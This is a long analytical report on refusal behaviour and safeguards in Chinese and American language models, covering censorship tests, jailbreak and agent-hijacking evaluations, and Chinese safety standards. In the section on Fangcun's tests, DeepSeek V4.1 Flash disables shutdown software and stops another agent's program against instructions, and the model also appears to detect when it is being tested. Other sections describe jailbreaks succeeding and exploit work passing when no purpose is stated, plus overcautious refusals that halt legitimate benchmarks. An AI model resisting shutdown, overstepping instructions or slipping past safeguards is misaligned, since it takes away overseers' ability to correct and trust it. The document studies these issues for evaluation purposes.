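| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |

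Yadav and colleagues single out DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B as models that actively apply censorship, but neither result is that clear. For Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the replies to the topic-only prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the researchers left these out when they calculated its refusal rate. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies.

The DeepSeek entry is a distilled model, Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's answers, rather than R1 itself. Llama 3.3 refused about 1% of the topic-only prompts and the DeepSeek version about 12%, although the DeepSeek version refused fewer of the original prompts. Some of R1's political refusals may have carried over through the training, as CrowdStrike's coding tests also suggest.

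Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the only model in the test that a Chinese company built from scratch, refused fewer of the topic-only prompts than GPT-4o did, so the results do not divide neatly by country. However, Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and its result is weak evidence about newer Chinese models.

The method has a more basic weakness: reducing a request to its topics removed the task along with the political intent. One of the original prompts used by Yadav and colleagues asked for a plan to help American protesters regroup after arrests, while its replacement would ask only whether the model can discuss such protests. A drop in refusals could therefore mean that the model had originally refused because of the politics, the possible harm or the task. The paper interprets a drop first as a sign of censorship and later as a sign of its absence. The method also doesn't always remove the politics, since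 a topic such as Taiwanese independence is political even without a request.

In another test, Yadav and colleagues removed the concept of politics from the internal workings of two American models, OLMo and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the prompts. Llama's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's fell from 21% to 9%. This is better evidence that politics itself triggered many of Llama's refusals.

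Yadav and colleagues also applied a known attack designed to weaken refusals to the original prompts. Refusal rates fell for some models but rose from 39% to 66% for Qwen and from 37% to 63% for GPT-4o.

### Propaganda and true criticism of China

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting three kinds of claims: harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, harmless political facts, and well-documented statements critical of China. Propaganda is a milder hazard than a weapon or a cyberattack, but the same models received both political criticism and harmful material in the same kinds of prompt.

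| Posts that repeated the claim | State propaganda | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits the claim that political refusals are firmer than hazard refusals. It promoted two thirds of the propaganda but fewer than a fifth of the true statements critical of China. Its refusals about China are unusual, but the amount of propaganda it promoted is not, since Gemini promoted about as much. GLM-5.2 promoted nearly everything, while Kimi K3 resisted both propaganda and criticism of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi could answer.

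Quelle and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that censorship accounts for part of DeepSeek's and Kimi's apparent resistance to propaganda. Claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets probably seldom criticise China, so a filter against such criticism would rarely block them. Kimi also wrote posts for 88% of the harmless facts, so it wasn't avoiding politics altogether. The researchers tested only in English and used a language model to judge the posts; its judgments matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

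García-Ferrero and colleagues reduced political refusals in a single model while it kept 99% safety performance on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal are therefore separable enough for a developer to weaken political control without losing the refusal of harmful requests.

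## DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 compared

Three models Chinese companies released in 2026 differed widely in how well they refused hazardous requests. Under a jailbreak, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered almost every request testers tried, while GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, still refused most requests for help with cyberattacks. But GLM-5.2 never refused to write attack code when testers did not mention a malicious purpose, and Moonshot AI's safeguards for Kimi K3 did not stop that model from doing similar work.

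DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot work under the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain why their models differ. The cause may be the companies' own choices or differences between the tests.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard test | FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Openly harmful requests, asked plainly | Refused all | Refused most (cyber only) | No result |
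| The same requests under a jailbreak | Answered 98–100% | Refused most (cyber only) | No result |
| Attack code, no malicious purpose stated | No result | Refused none of 10 tasks | Safeguards did not stop it |
| Public agent hijacking attacks | No result | None succeeded | No result |
| Political questions | No result | No result | No result |

The columns are hard to compare directly because the three tests overlap so little. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 allows a fairer comparison, since CAISI also ran its safeguard and hijacking tests on a DeepSeek V4 model and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6.

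### DeepSeek V4 Pro under attack

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. But when testers used attacks to get around these refusals, 98 to 100% of requests succeeded.

FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so the result applies to DeepSeek's service as well as the model. If DeepSeek uses a filter on this API like the one it described for R1, the filter gave little protection against FAR.AI's attacks. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. FAR.AI doesn't report the number of requests or any results for an American model, so its figures are better evidence of V4 Pro's weakness than of a gap between Chinese and American models.

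The British AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro refused cyber tasks only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and that these refusals did not prevent the testing.

V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, which were openly harmful, but few of the institute's tasks, which measure technical skill. This suggests that its refusals depend on how obvious the harm in a request is. CAISI found a clearer case of this in GLM-5.2.

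### Malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Z.ai had published no results of its own on either subject.

CAISI's private set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests covers planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both when CAISI asked plainly and when it used the most effective public jailbreak. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered nearly all malicious requests under a jailbreak. The difference is too large to be explained by small changes in the questions.

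Language models judged whether each reply complied fully with the request. CAISI measured detail by counting how many relevant keywords the reply contained, using a separate list for each question.

The best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's keyword score. An attacker seeking a detailed answer would therefore usually have done better to ask directly, though the model would still have refused most of the time. CAISI does not explain the drop. GLM-5.2 may have detected the jailbreak and refused more often, or the jailbreak may have made its answers vaguer.

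CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks, and a stronger description would be hard to justify from 30 requests. If a model complied fully with three of them, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be from about 2% to 27%. The test also did not include jailbreaks written specifically for GLM-5.2, which would probably have worked more often.

*A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 alongside American models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Chinese and American models all did well on standard tests, but their worst-case safety rates under attack were below 6%. GLM-5.2's good result against public jailbreaks therefore doesn't mean it would withstand an attacker who spends time on it.

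### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI also has a private set of biology questions that it describes as sensitive rather than malicious. A student or vaccine researcher might have a good reason to ask some of them. CAISI recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave accurate instructions.

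GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. It also complied more often than the American models when jailbroken, although jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they had on the cyber requests.

The American models had their providers' filters on, which may account for part of their lead. CAISI ran the three Chinese models without filters, so filters can't explain why GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models. Z.ai may have trained its model to be more cautious about biology. It may also have made the model more cautious in general, in which case scientists with legitimate questions would get more refusals too.

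### Attempts to hijack GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking using invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of these three places, which gave 12 combinations. For each combination, it used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on a separate set of scenarios. A real attacker also has to choose an attack before using it on a victim, and choosing in advance kept CAISI from selecting an attack that did best in the final test by luck.

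None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, probably because the model recognised the planted instructions or ignored them. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since CAISI rated the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

As with Cisco's 50 out of 50, a perfect score on a limited test does not rule out occasional exceptions. A company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day would care about even a small failure rate.

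CAISI also used an automated system that tries one attack after another to find those suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. The search covered only one malicious task hidden in one kind of place, and CAISI ran it five times. This is weak evidence for a general ranking, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

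### Why requests without stated malice pass

For its last safeguard test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

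The 30 malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 had refused, also covered exploit writing. The main difference is that those requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. An ExploitBench task mentions no victim, and a security researcher might do the same work. When a company learns of a flaw, its engineers may build an exploit to see how much damage an attacker could do and how quickly they need to install the patch. A criminal could send the model an identical request and use the exploit against unpatched machines.

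If most of the malicious requests a model is trained to refuse include an admission of bad intent, the model may learn to respond to the admission instead of the technical work. Malicious work is even harder to recognize in a long task. Over 300 messages, an agent repeatedly compiles code, runs it and reads the error, and almost every step looks like ordinary debugging.

An attacker can therefore get help from GLM-5.2 without a jailbreak by not stating the purpose of the request. This makes the model's refusals on the 30 malicious requests less reassuring, because they would stop a careless user who announces a crime but not a competent attacker, who has no reason to announce it.

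Refusing all exploit work would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications).

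GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's biology tests, whereas CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked some sensitive questions. The two organisations used different material, and SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked less suspicious. SaferAI's result therefore probably applies to work with a plausible legitimate purpose, and it does not contradict CAISI's finding on openly malicious requests.

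### Kimi K3 and simulated attacks

Kimi K3 had the same gap as GLM-5.2. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting to develop exploits in ExploitBench tasks or attack a simulated company network. In the network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

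An order to attack a company's network can be legitimate, though it sounds more suspicious than a request to study a software flaw. Companies hire specialists to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses, and a model can't check whether the owner has agreed. The assessment does not give the wording of the task, so it's unclear how clearly the instructions pointed to a crime.

The two institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off, so those models' scores show how far K3 trailed in ability, but not whether an American model with its usual filters would have refused the same task.

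The assessment of K3 is also much narrower than that of GLM-5.2. It reports no tests with openly malicious requests, jailbreaks, biology questions or hijacking attacks. The two institutes say K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They published their first results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably hadn't downloaded the model in the usual way. They don't say whether any of Moonshot's own filters were active, but any that were didn't block the exploit work.

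In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, K3 was the strictest of the three models on state propaganda but still attempted the cyberattacks. A good result on one kind of hazard is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

### DeepSeek's later model as an agent

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash in 34 evaluations of whether the model, working as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. These tests concern agent behaviour more than refusals of hazardous requests, because in most of the scenarios the danger comes from how the agent does its work rather than from a user who wants to do harm.

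The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools. However, when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model seems to have prioritized its unfinished task unless told otherwise. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

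Fangcun said that it took no money or free computing from DeepSeek and used the public version of the service. It also warned that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun dates its tests from 4 to 25 October, although it gives the model's release date as 17 October. The tests before the release may have covered older models for comparison.

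In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the group's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, describes the faults as common to large models, not peculiar to DeepSeek. According to the article, V4.1 Flash approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Chief scientist Dong Yinpeng argues that checking an agent's final output is no longer enough, because harm can arise at any point during its task.

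Fangcun's results suggest that DeepSeek improved some kinds of safety within a few months, but they don't show whether a jailbreak still works as reliably on V4.1 Flash as it did on V4 Pro.

### Choices that differ between companies

The three companies' 2026 models seem to respond similarly to cyber requests with no stated malice. V4 Pro seldom refused them, and testers report no refusals from GLM-5.2 or K3 that stopped their work. The models differ more in how well they resist jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to both than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. All of these models ran without added filters, so the differences probably come from training, although CAISI did not examine their training.

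On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release before. Moonshot had also planned a gap of up to 11 days between releasing K3 and publishing its weights, but if Wagner is right, it did not publicly justify that gap on safety grounds.

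Z.ai had reason to be careful, because it had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well below it at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Identity checks address a problem that refusal training can't solve, since a researcher and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words.

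Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or altered the model once the weights were public. The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to improve the refusal training and gave its security partners a head start.

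Chinese law leaves companies much of this choice. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found published safety results for 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. According to the firm, China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of the most advanced models to assess or publish the risks posed by a model's capabilities.

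The 3.6% figure measures disclosure, since companies may test their models privately. It also gives every release equal weight, though a developer may reasonably publish less about a minor version than about a new flagship. SemiAnalysis provides no comparable figure for American companies. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a leading text model, so outsiders who want to compare the companies have to rely on tests such as CAISI's.

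DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot must all follow the same rules on political content, yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models. Political rules alone therefore can't determine a model's hazard safeguards. They could still weaken safeguards at all three companies, but comparing only Chinese models would not reveal an effect they all share.

### The missing political tests

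None of the official 2026 evaluations of these three models included political questions. CAISI's May evaluation of V4 Pro covers running cost and nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It does not test refusals or hijacking. Readers can therefore roughly compare political and hazard results for the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025, but not for these three.

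Quelle and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 repeated well-documented criticism of China far more often than V4 Pro or K3. In CAISI's tests, it also resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models. This is consistent with political control weakening hazard safeguards, but the evidence comes from different tests of very few models, and there is no jailbreak result for K3. GLM-5.2 also repeated more state propaganda than either of the other two.

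## The case that political control crowds out hazard safeguards

Before a company launches a public chatbot in China, regulators expect it to test whether the chatbot refuses forbidden political questions. No comparable official test covers requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The crowding-out claim is that companies spend so much effort on political control that they have too little left for safeguards against serious hazards. The rival explanation is that hazard safeguards are weak because nobody requires them, and that they would be just as weak if China had no censorship.

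Both explanations could account for a model that recites the official line on Taiwan and writes malware when jailbroken, but they imply different outcomes if the political rules were removed.

### What companies have to test

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as the benchmark for that assessment. This technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies test their own service or hire an agency to do it, then submit a report when they register the service. If they test it themselves, their legal representative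 must sign the report.

Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and MiniMax all helped draft it. The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended and not compulsory in itself, but it was written to support the registration process, so companies have good reason to follow it. However, CSET, the research centre that translated both documents, says in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards in their rush to release new models.

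Both documents list the same 31 risks and set the same minimum test sizes. They also set a minimum for each risk, which gives the group figures below. Companies can fill the rest of each test as they like.

| Group of risks | Risks | Keywords | Questions that test outputs | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 | 180 |
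| Commercial violations | 5 | None | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None | 140 | None |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | None | 40 | None |
| Left to the company | – | 7,500 | 870 | 160 |
| **Minimum total** | **31** | **10,000** | **2,000** | **500** |

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity. Officials can also apply two others to political speech, false and harmful information and a catch-all for other illegal content, so a broader count would be five.

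None of the 31 items mentions weapons, malware or cyberattacks. The closest ones cover promoting terrorism, extremism or violence, but a recipe for a nerve agent doesn't promote any of these. The catch-all could cover such a recipe, as could an item on endangering other people's health. A company may therefore include weapons questions in its tests, but it can pass without them.

The minimum number of political questions is smaller than the phrase "socialist core values" might suggest. Of the 500 questions that a model should refuse, at least 60 must cover the three plainly political risks, and the minimum for discrimination is higher than the minimum for the whole core values group. A company whose tests are mostly about politics has gone well beyond the political minimum.

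### How the refusal test works

Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer. These must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions on each. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything about China.

The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of the permitted ones. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

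These thresholds are averages across all the risks, so a model can meet them while failing completely on one risk. Suppose 20 of a company's 500 forbidden questions concern terrorism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would still refuse 96% of the questions. The same is true of separatism or any other risk with only 20 questions, so the pass mark itself does not make political refusals any firmer than others.

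Neither document requires the refusal test to include jailbreaks. The 2025 standard requires companies to monitor user input for injection and adversarial attacks, but a company can meet the 95% threshold by testing with plain questions alone.

Under the general provisions in chapter 4 of TC260-003, companies should pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons. However, the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so companies do not have to report on this clause. The 2025 standard has no equivalent clause in its requirements or risk list.

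The gaps probably reflect where the list came from. TC260-003 defines illegal and unhealthy information by reference to China's rules on online content, which predate the first popular chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft's prohibitions generally match those rules. Officials wrote the content rules for things people post, such as a call for independence or a defamatory article, and had less reason to think about a machine that explains how to do something dangerous when a user asks.

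### What political control could use up

Political control can crowd out hazard safeguards only if both draw on the same limited resources. The most likely ones are staff, training data, reviewers' attention and the number of refusals a company will tolerate.

A company needs people to write at least 3,000 test questions and collect 10,000 keywords, then update the questions every month and the keywords every week. It also needs monitoring staff in proportion to the size of its service, who must keep up with national policy as part of their job. But the required checks are not very expensive. For a text-only model, people must examine at least 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 replies in the refusal test. At two minutes each, these 5,600 checks would take one person less than five weeks. Training a model to pass will cost more, though nobody outside the companies knows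 how much. Staff are also only partly interchangeable between political and hazard work, because someone who can recognise a slight to the national image may know nothing about pathogens.

The argument that political and hazardous-request refusals compete for training data is less convincing. Developers teach refusals with examples, and under the 2025 standard at least one person must review every example written for safety training. This adds work, but developers can add examples about weapons without removing any about Taiwan. The four main Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every plain hazardous request and most political ones, so they had evidently learned both kinds of refusal.

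Reviewers' attention is a more plausible bottleneck. A manager who must sign a report on 31 risks will want results for those risks, and will ask about jailbreaks for toxin recipes only if someone else raises the subject. When a release is due within days, problems that could delay registration come first.

A model may refuse only 5% of permitted questions, but this cap need not force a company to loosen its hazard refusals to make room for political ones. The permitted questions must cover China, gender, age, occupation and health, but not chemistry or computer security. A model could therefore refuse every question about chemistry and still pass, unless the company had chosen to include chemistry in its question bank. The cap mostly limits political refusals, because a model trained to refuse subversive requests is likely to refuse some harmless ones about Chinese history too. Users may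 lose patience with a chatbot that refuses too often, which could discourage refusals of every kind, but American companies face the same pressure.

### The argument in its strongest form

A Chinese company has to satisfy its regulator on politics before it can offer a chatbot to the public, but the official refusal test doesn't penalize it if the model explains how to make a toxin. Its safety team is limited and its competitors release new models every few weeks, so managers finish the political work first and spend whatever time remains on hazards. That is enough time to teach the model to refuse a plain request for malware, but not to make the refusal hold under a jailbreak, because that requires repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

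This account explains why hazard refusals might exist but break easily, and it has some support from people in the industry. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and that the authorities focus on content. Several people the organisation spoke to said that American restrictions on computing power leave labs with fewer resources for testing. If resources are that tight, political work is more likely to displace other work. But the restrictions could also weaken safeguards even without censorship.

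The argument holds only if companies would redirect the effort they now spend on political control to hazard safeguards, an assumption its supporters seldom state. If DeepSeek no longer had to train its models on politics, it might use the time to make them faster or cheaper. In that case, political control would have been crowding out product development rather than hazard safeguards.

### Who makes the argument

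Alex Colville of the China Media Project came close to this argument in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, his December 2025 Lingua Sinica article about his group's jailbreaks. He asks why a country so concerned with AI regulation trails the much less regulated United States on basic safety, and answers that the Chinese state puts other goals first. He cites the 2017 national AI plan, which he reads as putting China's international standing ahead of security, and a target of 70% AI adoption across society and the economy within two years. He also describes local governments that have overlooked safety rules when growth was at stake.

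Colville counts suppressing sensitive speech among the state's objectives, but he doesn't argue that it takes staff or money away from hazard safeguards. Most of his examples concern economic ambition and prestige. His explanation would hold even if censorship required no staff or money, so it describes something closer to neglect than to crowding out.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also links politics and security. It places the claim that Chinese models are becoming more ideologically aligned next to CAISI's hijacking result for DeepSeek's agents, and attributes the most significant risks to the political system that builds the models. Its summary and introduction do not claim that one problem causes the other, and the same system could produce both without political control taking resources from security. CAISI's results for Kimi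 K2 Thinking contradict the claim that ideological alignment deepens "with every new model".

Neither Colville nor CNAS gives figures for what companies spend on political control, so the claim can only be tested by its predictions.

### How neglect differs

A hypothetical company has ten safety staff, seven of whom work on political content and one on weapons and cyberattacks. If China abolished its political rules, some of the seven would move to weapons and cyberattacks if crowding out is correct, but none would if neglect is correct, because in that case the company never saw a reason to assign more than one person to that work.

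Several people who know the Chinese system describe something like neglect. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed as a drafter of both testing documents. According to the summary, China does not require regular red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reporting to the government. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that no leading Chinese company has published a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, although the government already has the tools to demand one.

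An index published by the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 shows companies responding to what the state requires. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework and all received a D. Yet reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that Beijing mandates, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. No company in the index, including the American ones, scored above a C.

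The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Crowding out | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Across companies | Those that do more political work have weaker hazard safeguards, other things being equal | Hazard safeguards depend on a company's own motives and are unrelated to its political work |
| Over time | Hazard safeguards weaken when political demands rise and recover when they fall | Hazard safeguards change with pressure from regulators, customers or the public |
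| If China added hazard rules | Companies struggle to meet both demands, and political control or other safety work suffers | Hazard safeguards improve with no loss of political control |

Both could be partly true, and political control could also help hazard safeguards. A company that already has keyword lists, trained reviewers and a filter needs less money to add weapons to the list. DeepSeek's filter for R1 already covers both politics and hazards. A company with no censorship duties would have had to build that filter for hazards alone.

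### Comparing companies

GLM-5.2 is the best example in support of crowding out, because it was both harder to jailbreak than its Chinese rivals and more likely to repeat criticism of China. If Z.ai put fewer resources into political control, it may have had more left for security.

Other cases are evidence against crowding out. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 tightened political control without making the model less secure. Comparing the two versions of R1 is more useful than comparing companies, because DeepSeek's size, staff and general approach changed little in the four months between them. Kimi K3 resisted both state propaganda and criticism of China.

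Comparisons between companies can also mislead. A rich company can afford both strict political control and strong hazard safeguards, while a poor one may do neither well. Comparing the two would make political control appear to help safeguards, even if each company had to trade one against the other. Political control could also appear to weaken safeguards when it doesn't, because a company that wants foreign customers might both relax its political control and strengthen its security to attract them. That motive could explain GLM-5.2's record.

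Colville cites DeepSeek's own technical papers, which report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba has to satisfy the same Chinese regulators as DeepSeek, so freedom from political testing cannot explain Alibaba's lower rate.

The neglect explanation fits these differences better, because it allows companies to differ in how much they care about hazards. But this also makes it hard to refute, because any safeguard, strong or weak, can be explained by assuming the company had or lacked its own motive. To test the explanation properly, a study would have to measure those motives separately, for instance by how much a company earns from foreign business customers.

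A simple form of neglect explains why V4 Pro refused every plain hazardous request but answered nearly all of them under attack. If companies train their models for tests made up of plain questions, the refusals will work on plain questions but may fail under attack. Political refusals should then be fragile too, and rewording overturned most of them in Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests. If political control had crowded out hazard safeguards, the extra effort should have made the political refusals more robust. However, companies may have worked harder on subjects such as Taiwan than on the authoritarian projects that made up most of the requests in those tests.

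### Changes over time

The best test of crowding out would compare the jailbreak rates of Chinese models from before and after August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu tested one model from before that date, but only on politics, so there is no earlier jailbreak rate to use.

The testing requirements have hardly changed since February 2024, when TC260 set the 31 risks, the question bank sizes and the 95% and 5% thresholds that the 2025 standard kept. They therefore cannot explain why some hazard safeguards improved in 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen the model's safeguards, and Fangcun found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaved more safely as an agent than earlier V4 models in several areas. Neither company is known to have relaxed its political control to make these improvements.

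This favours neglect as the explanation, because concern about AI agents and cyberattacks grew sharply in 2026 while the political requirements did not change. The evidence is still weak, because written requirements are a poor guide to how strictly officials enforce them, and companies' safety budgets may have grown enough to hide any trade-off.

### The count of published safety results

In its October 2026 count, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases. The count measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how many releases were tested. Arab 48's Arabic news report *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains how the firm counted.

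SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, then searched their model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. It counted a result only if the developer gave a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or refusals. General statements about safety training did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document describing safety evaluations and attack tests, but that description is not a result for a particular model.

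SemiAnalysis also did not extend the results for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested one model and released it in ten sizes would have a disclosure rate of 10%, even if the same result applied to all ten. Partly for this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety. The Indian Express reports that 813 releases had no disclosure, which leaves 13 that disclosed something but not a result that could be counted.

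The count also doesn't help us choose between crowding out and neglect. Companies that register a service have to run the official tests, including political questions, and submit the results to the regulator. Many of those results would probably have met SemiAnalysis's definition, which includes refusal behaviour, if companies had published them, but most evidently stayed private. The lack of published weapons tests is therefore weak evidence that companies ran none.

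China does not require developers to publish dangerous-capability results, and they rarely do. This fits the claim of neglect in one respect, but it is neglect of disclosure. A company could be careful about hazards without publishing its results.

### Official attention to hazards

The state pays some attention to serious hazards. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, records that TC260 issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Cyberspace Administration also oversees online political content, so one agency now promotes both kinds of safeguard.

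TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI greatly lowers the skill needed for a cyberattack, since an attacker can give instructions in ordinary language. It also describes agents that attack systems on their own initiative, and models that deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. It attributes unreliable safeguards partly to training that fails to instill safety rules, and to attackers who plant instructions to get around them. Outside testers have found both weaknesses in Chinese models.

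Officials have discussed weapons too. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration. The report covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for missiles.

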